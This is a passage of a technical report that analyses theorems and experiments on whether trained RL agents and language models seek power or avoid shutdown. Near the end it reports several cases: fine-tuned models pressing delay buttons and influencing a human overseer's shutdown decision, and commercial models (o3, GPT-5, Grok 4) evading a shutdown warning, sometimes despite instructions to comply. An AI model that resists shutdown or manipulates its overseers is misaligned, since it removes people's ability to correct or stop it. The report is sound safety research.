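The theorem is that in every orbit, at least n times as many inputs favour B as favour A. To prove this by counting, suppose k members of an orbit favour A. Rearranging each of them in n ways gives nk inputs that favour B, all in the same orbit and, by the third condition, all distinct. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the inputs in the orbit therefore favour B.

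In the nine-cell example, the shutdown state can swap rewards with any of the nine cells, so n is 9 and farsighted optimal agents enter the grid for at least 90 per cent of each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also proves that more swaps guarantee a stronger tendency for average-optimal policies, a question that Turner and colleagues left open in 2021. In the eight-state environment with two rooms, the guaranteed share of each orbit that favours avoiding shutdown rises from a half to three-quarters.

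A retargetable procedure can take inputs other than reward functions. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a Pac-Man player receives a number from 1 to 6, dies if it is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping the 1 for any of the other five numbers changes the outcome from death to survival, so this procedure is retargetable even though it has no goal.

### Four ways to choose a first move

Turner and Tadepalli compare several procedures on the opening move of Montezuma's Revenge. The player can climb down a ladder, press up (which does nothing), go left, go right or jump. Set A contains only climbing down, and set B contains the other four moves.

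- A random chooser picks from B four times in five under every reward function. It qualifies trivially, because no input ever favours A.
- A stubborn chooser always climbs down. Changing the rewards has no effect on it, so it isn't retargetable.
- A maximiser takes the move with the highest immediate reward. Whenever that is climbing down, swapping its reward with that of any other move changes the choice, so the maximiser is 4-retargetable.
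- A bandit algorithm has to find out what each move pays. It usually takes the move with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four.

In the formal version of the bandit, each move always gives the same reward, and the algorithm's estimate of that reward is exact after one try. The algorithm therefore settles on the best move if it ever tries it. The probability that it never tries the best move in T trials is at most (1 − ε/4)ᵀ, which is about 8 per cent for ε = 0.1 and T = 100. Turner and Tadepalli treat this probability as close to zero and conclude that the bandit is 4-retargetable.

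For ε = 0.01 the same bound is 78 per cent, so the proof needs enough exploration. The conclusion can still hold with less. If the algorithm starts with equal estimates and breaks ties at random, it treats all five moves alike. Any reward function that makes it climb down more than half the time then has four rearrangements, each of which makes it choose a different one of the other moves just as often. But if the initial estimates favour climbing down, the learner can resemble the stubborn chooser. With ε = 0.01 and only one move that has a higher reward than climbing down, it will never try that move in about 78 per cent of runs, and will keep climbing down.

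### Choosing among outcomes

The same n-fold result holds for many procedures that choose among complete outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for agents that pick at random among outcomes that are good enough, agents that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best, agents that favour high rewards with some probability, and even agents that minimise reward. A reward-minimising Pac-Man player tends to survive at first because immediate death is only one of many outcomes, any of which could be the worst.

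A simple count of the agents that avoid shutdown is hard to interpret. With IID rewards, any procedure that treats the ten resting places of the nine-cell example alike will send 10 per cent of agents to shutdown, whether it selects the best place, the worst or a random one. Finding that 90 per cent avoid shutdown therefore wouldn't show that the agents had learned anything about their rewards. The researcher would also have to check that each agent's choice fits its own reward function.

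Selecting a random destination differs from acting at random, just as, in Turner and Tadepalli's comparison, driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. Agents that select a random resting place enter the grid 90 per cent of the time, while agents that toss a coin at the start enter it 50 per cent of the time.

Whether an agent compares actions or outcomes can also reverse the prediction of what it will do. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down immediately. The bandit, which compares only first moves, will tend to choose one of the other four moves and die. A farsighted optimal policy compares the outcomes it can reach later, most of which require staying alive, so it will tend to climb down. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability over actions alone is less worrying and less useful. Whether a learner resembles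 the bandit or the farsighted policy depends on how many later outcomes it has discovered.

### Why DQN stays in the first room

Turner and Tadepalli analyze reinforcement learning using the reward functions that weight each kind of item and give the reward at the end of the episode. They first consider DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 algorithm that uses a neural network to make the estimates in Q-learning. In published results, DQN scored zero on the ordinary version of Montezuma's Revenge.

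They infer from this score that DQN never obtained the first key. The player needs that key to leave the room, and all the other items are outside. An agent that never picks up an item gets zero reward at every step, whatever the reward weights are. DQN would therefore receive the same training signal as in the published experiments under every set of weights, and would learn the same behaviour. No rearrangement of the weights can get it out of the first room, so it isn't retargetable in this respect.

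The inference is plausible but has a small gap. A score of zero shows that the finished policy didn't collect the key, but the argument requires that DQN never collected it during training either. Rewarding more of the game's screens wouldn't necessarily help, because rewards in rooms the agent never reaches can't affect what it learns.

The second case is a hypothetical algorithm that can explore as far as the room with the sword. If the weights are positive and all different and the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights makes the agent leave. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better, can discover more combinations of items and remember how to reach them, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable. They didn't test this by training it on rearranged rewards.

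### An agent that has found part of the grid

The nine-cell example shows how much incomplete exploration could matter. Suppose an agent knows the reward for shutdown and has found m of the nine cells. It chooses the best resting place it knows. If the rewards had no influence on which cells it found, each of the m + 1 known places is equally likely to be the best, so

probability of choosing shutdown = 1/(m + 1).

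One way to choose m is to suppose that the agent has found every cell within a certain distance of the entry corner.

| Furthest cell found | Cells found | Agents that choose shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Entry corner | 1 | 50% |
| 1 step away | 3 | 25% |
| 2 steps away | 6 | 14% |
| 3 steps away | 8 | 11% |
| 4 steps away | 9 | 10% |

The errors all favour shutdown. An agent for which shutdown is best will still choose it, since the cells it has missed are worse. With three cells found, 25 per cent of agents shut down. This is the right choice for 10 per cent, while the other 15 per cent would have entered the grid if they had known more.

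Shutdown is also much easier to find than the opposite corner of the grid. A learner that begins by choosing actions at random tries shutdown in half its episodes. If it has four moves after entering the grid, it reaches the opposite corner in about 3 per cent of the episodes in which it enters, or 1.5 per cent of all episodes. It may therefore need dozens of episodes to see the whole grid.

An agent that has never tried shutdown may make the opposite error and stay in the grid when shutdown would be better. The two errors can cancel in the overall shutdown rate. Suppose every agent has found three cells, but only 40 per cent know about shutdown and the rest never choose it. If 25 per cent of those who know about it shut down, the overall rate is 10 per cent, the same as for optimal agents. Yet 6 per cent of all agents wrongly shut down, and another 6 per cent wrongly stay in the grid.

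How an agent explores can matter more than how many cells it visits. If it searches until it finds a cell with a higher reward than shutdown, and chooses shutdown only after trying all nine, its first move will be optimal under every reward function, even if it has visited only one or two cells.

### POWER for agents that can't find their options

POWER, as defined for optimal agents, is misleading when most options are hard to find. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy buys the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the player has the power to win.

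A small environment with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions shows how learning algorithms can depart from optimal policies. At the start, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. From the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. From the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that experiments at random will soon learn to reach both terminal states on the left but only the fifth on the right, because it has practically no chance of finding the other two.

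For the variant of POWER that uses the agent's own policy, uniform rewards between 0 and 1 give these values as γ approaches 1:

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three terminal states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The right-hand state has more options, but the middle agent has more power on the left because it can't find two of the options on the right. If it went right, it would seek POWER in the original sense but lose it in the bounded sense.

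In the nine-cell example, an agent that knows how to reach m cells and stay in any of them has a POWER of m/(m + 1) in the grid. An agent that knows only the entry corner has the same POWER, 0.5, in the grid and in shutdown. An agent that knows three cells has a POWER of 0.75 in the grid.

Researchers could measure bounded POWER for real learning algorithms by training a separate policy on each of many reward functions, starting all the policies from the same state and averaging their normalised returns. This would need far more computation than value iteration, which gives the value of every state at once. The result would also depend on the algorithm and the length of training, as it should if the aim is to describe what these agents can do.

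### Stopping before the policy is optimal

Training often stops before the policy is optimal. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) considers policies that fall short of optimal by at most ε per time step on average. This ε is unrelated to the bandit's exploration rate. He proves that if one action strictly seeks more POWER than another, or is strictly more likely to be optimal, the inequality still holds when ε is small enough. If ε is as large as the range of the rewards, every policy qualifies. He doubts that these results are of much practical interest, because the permitted ε may be extremely small.

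In the nine-cell example, the gap in POWER between the grid and shutdown is 0.4, so the grid still has more POWER for any ε below 0.4. The share of agents that shut down is more sensitive to ε. If a policy is good enough when it is within ε of optimal, this share ranges from (1 − ε)¹⁰/10, when agents shut down only if no policy that enters the grid is good enough, to about 0.1 + ε for small ε, when they shut down whenever doing so is good enough.

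| Permitted shortfall per step | Agents that shut down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 9 to 11% |
| 0.1 | 3 to 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 50% |

These limits show that the agents' reward may not be enough to predict their shutdown rate. Agents that earn within 0.1 of the optimal reward perform well by most standards, but their shutdown rate could be a third of the optimal rate or double it.

Turner and Tadepalli address early stopping with a conjecture, which they didn't prove. If a sequence of decision procedures converges to one that favours B over A for most inputs, they expect that, under fairly mild conditions, every procedure late enough in the sequence does so too. Value iteration would be an example, since each sweep brings its values closer to the optimal ones.

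In the nine-cell example, suppose value iteration starts with all values at zero and doesn't discount. After t sweeps, a state's value is the highest total reward an agent can collect in t steps, including the reward for the state itself. If the agent then moves to the state with the higher value, it enters the grid for 50 per cent of reward functions after one sweep and 62.5 per cent after two. From four sweeps onwards, the share is between 0.9 × (1 − 1/t) and 0.9, so it is at least 81 per cent after ten sweeps and 89 per cent after a hundred. Stopping early lowers the share, but never below 50 per cent.

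The full nine-to-one ratio is harder to preserve. In some orbits, one state has a reward of 1, another has slightly less than 1 and the rest have 0. If the difference is small enough, an agent that plans t steps ahead will take the second-best reward at shutdown instead of walking to the best one. Then 91 members of the orbit favour the grid and 19 favour shutdown, a ratio of less than five to one. Such an orbit exists for every finite number of sweeps. The conjecture's conditions would have to exclude nearly tied rewards, or the required number of sweeps would have to vary between orbits.

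Value iteration uses a correct model of the environment, but a learning algorithm that stops early may also have missing or misleading experience. Even a proof of the conjecture for value iteration therefore wouldn't establish what happens in training.

### Initial values, discounting and neural networks

The starting point of training can favour one branch. In value iteration, each sweep multiplies the influence of the initial values by γ. At γ = 0.99, an initial value still has 37 per cent of its original weight after 100 sweeps and less than 1 per cent after 500. Turner and Tadepalli note that the effect disappears in the limit, but training may end long before then.

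In Q-learning, the initial value estimates also affect which actions the agent tries. If they are zero and all rewards are positive, the first action the agent takes gets a higher estimate than the untried ones, and an agent that explores little may keep choosing it. If the estimates start above any total reward the agent could receive, an action's estimate falls once the agent tries it, so the agent moves on to the others. Two researchers who use the same algorithm and reward functions but different initial estimates could therefore get different shutdown counts.

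The discount factor used in training may be lower than the one a researcher assumes when predicting the result. For the first reward function in the nine-cell example, the optimal choice changes from shutting down to entering the grid at a discount factor of about 0.94. An agent trained perfectly at γ = 0.9 would therefore shut down, and a researcher who had computed the optimal policy at 0.99 would think training had failed. Across all reward functions, training with a low discount factor reduces the share of agents that enter the grid towards 50 per cent.

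Neural networks introduce a different kind of error. A table can store a separate estimate for each cell, but a network tends to give similar estimates to situations that look alike. In the extreme case, a network that couldn't distinguish the nine cells would give them all the same estimate, close to their average reward. It would then rank shutdown above the cells half the time, because it couldn't represent one cell being much better than the rest.

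IID rewards are especially hard for a network to learn because a cell's appearance doesn't predict its reward. Turner and Tadepalli say that such rewards would look like random noise to a person, and that rewards based on features, such as the number of swords, make it easier to train a competent policy. Replacing IID rewards with feature-based ones therefore changes both what is optimal and how closely the trained agents approach it. Comparing only the trained agents' counts wouldn't separate the two effects.

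### Exploration methods that favour survival

Some algorithms give the agent a bonus for encountering something new. Turner and colleagues mention that avoiding death in Atari games helps both an agent that seeks novelty and one that is trying to finish the game. In the nine-cell example, the grid has nine new states and shutdown has one. A large enough bonus would send agents into the grid whatever their random rewards were, and if training stopped while the bonus still affected their estimates, they would keep going there.

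To test whether the learning algorithm itself creates a preference for the grid, an experimenter could train some agents with every random reward set to zero, which would leave an optimal agent indifferent. A learning algorithm can also create the opposite preference. Turner and Tadepalli expect policies trained without any reward in Montezuma's Revenge to stay in the first room, so they exclude the all-zero reward function from their analysis.

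### Whether more capable algorithms seek more power

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. A useful learning algorithm has to work for many tasks, so changing the reward should change what the agent does. They infer that once algorithms are good enough, trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world. In 2022 they wrote that agents at the time were not dangerous because they could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

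The contrast between DQN and Go-Explore supports the first step, at least where exploration is the obstacle, and so does the calculation with m known cells. An agent is 1-retargetable from shutdown to the grid when it has found only the entry corner, and 9-retargetable when it has found all nine cells. Better exploration lowers the shutdown rate from 50 to 10 per cent and gives the agent more power in the grid.

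The second step doesn't hold in every environment. If agents initially avoid shutdown because they haven't discovered it, better exploration will lower the share that avoid it from 100 to 90 per cent. In the environment where going north was a detour, an untrained agent that chooses between two actions at random takes the POWER-seeking one half the time, while an optimal agent takes it for only a third of reward functions, so training would make agents seek POWER less often. Greater capability brings agents closer to the optimal proportion, which may be higher or lower than where they started.

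A system can also be capable without being retargetable. A program written only to play chess can play extremely well, even though no change to its settings would make it do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli's argument is stronger for general training methods, which people value because they can produce agents for many tasks.

Retargetability also lets designers control the result. It is a property of the training process, whereas power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. If designers give shutdown the highest reward in the nine-cell example, a highly retargetable process will produce an agent that shuts down, but a poorly retargetable one might not. Thorstad's objection that designers don't choose rewards at random therefore applies to this argument too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

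The claim about real-world agents also depends on the assumption that different rewards give trained agents different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation too, and note that an agent trained with a reward might not pursue it in situations unlike its training.

A direct test would measure retargetability instead of inferring it from an algorithm's reputation. The experimenter would take every trained agent that chose shutdown, swap the reward for shutdown with that of one grid cell, and train again from scratch. Repeating this for all nine cells gives the share of swaps that make the agent enter the grid. For farsighted optimal agents it is 100 per cent. For agents that know about shutdown and find the same m cells each time, it would be about 41 per cent with one cell, 73 per cent with three and 92 per cent with six. (Swaps with undiscovered cells sometimes work too,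 because they usually lower the reward for shutdown.)

Running this test on several algorithms, or on one algorithm at several stages of training, would test the argument's two steps separately, from capability to retargetability and from retargetability to power-seeking. If stronger algorithms earned more reward but their swaps succeeded no more often, that would count against the first step. If the swaps succeeded more often but the agents still didn't move towards the options with more POWER, even at forks where most reward functions favour those options, that would count against the second.

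## What trained policies do in gridworlds

No published study appears to have trained many agents on randomly sampled reward functions and counted how many avoid shutdown. Some of the closest experiments sample the rewards but count something other than shutdown avoidance, while others count how often agents delay shutdown but use rewards that the researchers chose.

| Experiment | Random rewards? | Policies | How researchers obtained them | What they measured |
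|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-state environments, 2024 | Yes | 5,000 optimal, 5,000 random | Planning and random choice, no training | Whether a classifier can tell them apart |
| Taxi game, 2024 | Yes | 100 | Tabular Q-learning | Whether a classifier can tell sparse rewards from dense ones |
| One gridworld with a delay button, 2025 | No | 10 | Tabular REINFORCE | Probability of delaying shutdown |
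| A gridworld with one variable coin, 2025 | One coin's value only | 10 per value | Tabular REINFORCE | Probability of delaying shutdown |
| Unfamiliar gridworlds, 2026 | No | 5 per algorithm | PPO and A2C, with neural networks | How fixed the choice of run length is |

(The table leaves out agents trained with special rewards meant to make them shut down safely. The calculations for the two-state example, the Taxi game and the proposed test are the author's.)

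### Recognising a policy that came from a reward function

In 2024, researchers turned the usual question round. They asked whether one can tell, from a policy alone, that it is optimal for some randomly drawn reward function. They compared two ways of producing a policy. Reward sampling draws a number between −1 and 1 for every transition and takes an optimal policy for the result. Policy sampling picks a random action in each state. They defined the coherence of a policy as

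P(policy, given reward sampling) / P(policy, given policy sampling).

Estimating this directly is infeasible except in the smallest environments, because any given policy is optimal for very few reward functions. The researchers therefore mixed equal numbers of policies from the two sources and trained a classifier to predict the source of each. If the classifier assigns probability c that a policy came from reward sampling, the policy's coherence is c/(1 − c).

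The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or switch in each. There are four policies: go to A and stay there, go to B and stay there, stay wherever you are, and always switch. Suppose each state has its own random reward. The best plan is to go to the better state and stay, so each of the first two policies is optimal for half of all reward functions. The other two are never optimal, unless the rewards tie. Policy sampling produces each of the four a quarter of the time. If a policy goes to A and stays, the probability that it came from reward sampling is

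(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3,

and its coherence is 2. For the two policies that are never optimal, both numbers are zero.

The best possible classifier would be right only 75 per cent of the time here, because half of the randomly chosen policies also go to one state and stay there. Moderate accuracy in this kind of task can therefore reflect overlap between the two sets of policies rather than a poor classifier.

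The example also depends on what gets its own reward. The 2024 researchers gave each transition its own reward, which can make always switching optimal because both switches may have high rewards. As γ approaches 1, always switching is optimal for 7/24 of reward functions, or about 29 per cent. With transition rewards, a policy that goes to A and stays has only a 59 per cent chance of coming from reward sampling, and the best possible classifier is right 62.5 per cent of the time.

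### Loops and onward moves

For their main test, the researchers generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions in each state. Actions were deterministic, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. The researchers varied how many transitions were rewarded, from one to all of them. They computed an optimal policy at γ = 0.9 for half of the environments and assigned a random policy to the other half, so no agent learned by trial and error.

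The classifier then received a few features of each policy, but not the rewards. The most informative feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put. The number of onward moves available from the states the policy leads to ranked second, followed by how soon the policy settles into a loop and how long the loop is. Combining features added about one to four percentage points of accuracy at most, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression.

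Policies were more likely to have come from reward sampling if they led to states with more onward moves, and less likely if they stayed put in more states. The researchers tentatively concluded that coherent policies preserve options.

The result about staying put has a simpler explanation. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, or 2.5 out of ten. A farsighted optimal policy usually has somewhere better to go and stays put only once it gets there. The same reasoning rules out "stay wherever you are" in the two-state example, where neither state offers more options. A policy that heads straight for a shutdown state would also stay put in only one state, so staying put in few states is a sign that a policy is heading for a particular place, whether or not it keeps its options open. The number of onward moves, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*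 also uses, is a closer measure of option-keeping.

These patterns depended on the structure of the environments. The researchers also tried environments with random transition probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions, computed an optimal policy for each, and found that no policy appeared more than three times. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all possible policies. The counts are weak evidence for this if those environments also had ten states and four actions, which would allow about a million policies. Even if half of those could never be optimal, a sample of 10,000 would rarely contain the same policy more than three times.

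### A hundred agents trained on random rewards

A follow-up study replaced exactly optimal policies with the policies Q-learning produces after a fixed amount of training, which can be computed in a more realistic environment. It used Taxi, a small OpenAI Gym game in which the agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. The researchers trained 50 agents on rewards drawn at random for every transition, and another 50 on random rewards for the terminal states only. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes.

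This study is the closest to the topic of this report because the rewards were random and the agents learned through training. But the researchers wanted to know whether a classifier could tell the two groups apart, and they didn't count how many agents kept options open or avoided ending the episode.

The classifier could tell them apart, reaching a loss below 0.2 on held-out policies with suitable settings and enough attempts. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, guessing would give 0.69, and 0.2 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 82 per cent. A graph neural network, which takes the environment as input in the form of a network of linked states, reached this level more reliably than an ordinary neural network. There were only 100 policies in total, so the held-out set must have been small.

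The researchers then applied the classifier to policies they had firm expectations about. It rated policies trained on Taxi's normal reward as more goal-directed than copies of trained policies with 70 to 80 actions altered so that the agent got stuck in loops. But the ratings of ordinary Taxi agents began to fall after about 10,000 episodes of training, even though more training shouldn't make an agent less goal-directed. The classifier had apparently learned something about how policies look after 1,000 episodes.

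The classifier may be detecting the parts of the table that training never updated. An agent that gets reward only at the end learns nothing about many states in 1,000 episodes. If the estimates start at zero and the code breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, the agent's policy will contain long stretches of that action, which a classifier could easily recognise. The researchers acknowledged that such quirks of training could mislead the classifier. They equalised the number of episodes between the groups, and suggested in hindsight that they should have equalised the agents' performance.

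The same hundred policies could also have shown whether trained agents avoid termination. In Taxi, a correct drop-off ends the episode, while some useless actions, such as trying to pick up a passenger who is already aboard, leave the agent where it is. When every transition has a random reward, at least one of these useless actions almost certainly has a reward close to the maximum. The agent can collect that reward repeatedly but can collect the drop-off reward only once, so nearly all farsighted optimal agents in this group should avoid finishing. In the other group, only the ending has any reward, and it is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half should finish. Comparing the trained policies with these two predictions would need no further training, though with 50 agents in each group, the standard error of the share that finish could be as large as seven percentage points.

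### Agents that can delay their own shutdown

Researchers have measured shutdown behaviour in gridworlds since at least 2017, when Leike and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. In one of them, they trained agents with two deep-learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow allowed shutdown and A2C learned to resist it, as Thornley, Roman and colleagues recount in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning, which an earlier theoretical paper had identified as safe to interrupt. The result shows that the choice of algorithm alone can determine whether an agent resists shutdown, but not how common resistance is across reward functions, because both algorithms trained on a reward the designers chose.

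Thornley and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent has four steps to collect coins before it shuts down. Entering a certain cell presses a button that delays shutdown by another four steps. The grid contains three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent can reach the coin worth 3 only if it presses the button; otherwise, the best it can do is collect the coin worth 2.

Ten agents learned from the ordinary reward, which is the value of each coin, using a tabular version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more probable when the rewards that follow them are high. After 131,072 runs through the grid, the agents pressed the button with a probability near 1. The paper's neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice between run lengths, which is 1 bit for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The agents averaged 0.199 on this score,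 about what an agent would score if it pressed the button 97 per cent of the time.

This directly measures trained agents delaying shutdown. But all ten agents had the same reward function, under which the most valuable coin is out of reach without pressing the button. Their agreement shows that REINFORCE reliably finds a good policy in this gridworld, but the ten agents provide only one sample for estimating how many reward functions favour delay.

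A second gridworld in the same paper has rewards that are closer to random. It has two coins, one always worth 1 and the other of variable value. Thornley and colleagues drew the variable coin's value between 0.01 and 100, with each tenfold range equally likely, and trained ten agents on the ordinary reward at each value. If each run length gives access to only one coin, optimal agents should choose the longer run for half of the draws, because the variable coin is as likely to be worth more than 1 as less.

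No theorem predicts that most agents will delay shutdown in such a gridworld, because neither run length offers more options than the other. A small change to the layout would make delay more common. If the longer run offered a choice of three coins and the shorter run offered one, agents had time to collect only one coin, and all four coin values were drawn from the same distribution, 75 per cent of optimal agents would delay shutdown.

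### A reward for varying the length of a run

The ordinary-reward agents were there for comparison. Thornley and colleagues' aim was to train agents that don't care when they shut down, using a reward they call DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent makes a series of runs through the same gridworld, with no memory of the earlier ones. Each time it collects a coin, it receives

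λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run score the same before the first factor is applied. The current run is number i in the series, there are k possible lengths, and N earlier runs had the same length as this one. If the agent had used all the lengths equally often, N would equal (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be 1. Because λ is between 0 and 1, the factor is smaller for overused lengths and larger for underused ones.

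For example, if λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent's first four runs were all long, then on the fifth a perfect long run earns 0.81 and a perfect short run earns about 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate on purpose and has to choose at random.

Over a series of 64 runs, an agent that always makes perfect long runs earns 18.8 in total. An agent that picks a length by coin toss and then collects the most it can has an expected total of 66.9. In a series this long, picking one length 70 per cent of the time would raise the expected total to 67.6, which contradicts the paper's theorem that only an even split is optimal.

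The ten agents trained on DReST split their choices almost evenly between run lengths, with an average neutrality of 0.9945. Their usefulness, the share of available coins they collected given the length of the run, was 0.900, compared with 0.936 for the agents trained on ordinary reward. Thornley and colleagues conclude that making agents shutdownable reduces their usefulness only slightly in this setting.

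That conclusion depends on the definition of usefulness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that technical solutions of this sort impose a high "safety tax" on performance. In the gridworld with three coins, an agent that always delays shutdown can collect 3 per run. A perfectly neutral agent collects 3 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5. That is a sixth fewer coins, but the neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because the score only compares runs of the same length.

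### Ordinary-reward agents in unfamiliar gridworlds

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the comparison with neural networks. They used PPO and A2C, two common algorithms that, like REINFORCE, adjust the policy directly, and trained five agents for each combination of algorithm and reward. They trained each agent for 100 million steps on 976 small gridworlds with coins, walls and a delay button, then tested it in gridworlds it had never seen.

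| Agents | Usefulness, training gridworlds | Usefulness, new gridworlds | Neutrality, new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The zeros in the last column mean that in each gridworld, the ordinary-reward agents almost always chose the same run length. An agent would score 0 whether it pressed the delay button in every gridworld or never pressed it. The published example shows an agent pressing the button, but the score doesn't measure how often these agents delayed shutdown.

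Usefulness can't fill the gap, because an agent can choose the wrong run length and still score 1 by collecting all the coins available for that length. But the scores show that the trained policies were not optimal. The ordinary-reward agents missed 5 to 9 per cent of the coins available for their chosen length even in gridworlds they had trained on, and about a third in new ones. A count based on optimal policies could therefore be much too high or much too low for these agents.

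Using this as evidence about power-seeking would require comparing the share of test gridworlds in which each agent pressed the button with the share in which pressing it was optimal. The researchers' code is public, so others could add this comparison. It would still cover only agents with a single goal, collecting coins, in many layouts, whereas the theorems cover many goals in a single layout.

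### Language models with a delay button

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of a similar choice. The model could press a button to get more time and reach the more valuable of two coins, or leave the button alone and collect the less valuable one. It pressed the button in all 1,000 test prompts after training on ordinary reward, and in 436 of them after DReST training.

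An optimal model would also press the button 1,000 times out of 1,000, because the coin that required extra time was always worth more. Drawing the two values independently would make the test more informative. The button gives the model time to reach either coin, so pressing it would be better for half of the draws and make no difference for the rest. A model that still pressed it every time would have learned to prefer the button itself, or at least to break ties in its favour.

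In another test, the model could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut it down. The version trained on ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer in 91 per cent of 100 prompts, compared with 47 per cent for the DReST version. In the published example, leaving the overseer alone is worth 23.5 coins on average and influencing them is worth 24.5. The prompt includes a statement that influence has the higher expected value, and the wording of the option repeats it. Much of the 91 per cent may therefore be due to the model having been trained to maximise coins and picking the option labelled as worth more.

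A revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 500 prompts in which influencing shutdown always raises the expected score. Before fine-tuning, Qwen chose to influence shutdown with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. After DReST training, those probabilities were 0.30 and 0.23. The starting figures come from the original models, so they don't show what training with ordinary reward would have taught the models. The original models were well short of maximising the score, which would require influencing shutdown every time.

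The revised study also includes control prompts, which matter because a model could score well by avoiding anything that looks like influence. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when doing so gave a better score at every run length. Llama became reluctant even then, so some of its improvement seems to come from a general aversion to influencing shutdown.

Other work has measured shutdown avoidance in already trained language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found ways to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of attempts. Instructing the models to comply lowered the rate to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google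 DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. However, a few companies built the thirteen commercial models for similar purposes, so their reward functions are nothing like a random sample.

### The missing test

Researchers could settle the question without much technical difficulty by training agents on many sampled reward functions, with several training runs for each, and comparing the agents' choices with those of optimal and random policies.

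The nine-cell example is a good place to start because the optimal share is known. Experiments should also include smaller grids, because the optimal share for farsighted agents falls as the grid shrinks, reaching 50 per cent in a one-cell grid. If the trained share falls in the same way, the layout is influencing the agents. If the trained share is far from 50 per cent in the one-cell grid, where neither side has an advantage, the cause must be the algorithm or the code.

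The experiment should also include the environment in which going north is a detour. If the share of trained agents going north were near a third, the optimal rate, it would mean that they had learned to pursue their own rewards. A share well above a half, the rate for random agents, would mean that training had made them favour POWER even where doing so is usually not optimal, which none of the theorems predicts.

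For each layout, an experimenter could draw 1,000 IID reward functions and train five agents on each, changing only the random seed, which determines the agent's early exploration and any initial network weights. If all five agents trained on a given reward function make the same choice, the reward function explains it, but if they split three to two, the seed affected the choice.

Training more seeds per reward function does not make up for sampling too few functions. If 90 per cent of agents enter the grid and agents with the same reward function always make the same choice, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 agents spread evenly over 200 functions, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 agents that each have a different function.

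The benchmark has to be the exact optimum for the problem the agents train on, so value iteration should use the same discount factor, termination rule and any time limit used in training. An agent whose episodes end after 20 steps has less reason to cross the grid than one that can stay on the far side forever. For each agent, the experimenter would then record the optimal first move, the move it made, and which resting places it had tried during training, so that failures of exploration can be identified.

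For neural networks, the experimenter should measure the random baseline before training instead of assuming it is 50 per cent, since an untrained network may happen to favour one action. Agents trained with every reward set to zero would provide a second baseline.

Computing time is not an obstacle. Cullen and colleagues' runs of 100 million steps took 8 to 27 hours on a laptop. If time is proportional to steps, a run of 100,000 steps, which should be ample for eleven states, would take half a minute to a minute and a half. All 5,000 runs for one layout and one algorithm would take two to six days on the same laptop. Tabular Q-learning would be much faster.

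The coin gridworlds would make a natural second stage. Their layouts already include a way to delay shutdown, so the experimenter would only need to draw the coin values at random for each agent. A 5 by 5 grid with three coins, one button and at most eight steps has no more than 3,200 combinations of position, remaining coins, button and time, so the optimal policy is still easy to compute. The agents in Thornley and colleagues' gridworld can see their position, the coins and the button, but not how much time is left. An optimal policy that uses the time left could earn more reward than any policy they can learn, so a fair comparison would have to either give the agents that information or compute the best policy that doesn't use it.

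## How trained agents behave in situations unlike their training

An agent may face a choice that never came up in its training. Its training rewards don't settle what it will do there, because they depended only on states the agent visited. Most of the experiments discussed so far tested agents in the environments where they had trained, so they say little about such choices. (The nine-cell figures below, and other calculations not credited to a source, are the author's. The nine-cell figures assume agents that act optimally for whatever goal they have learned.)

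### Running past the coin

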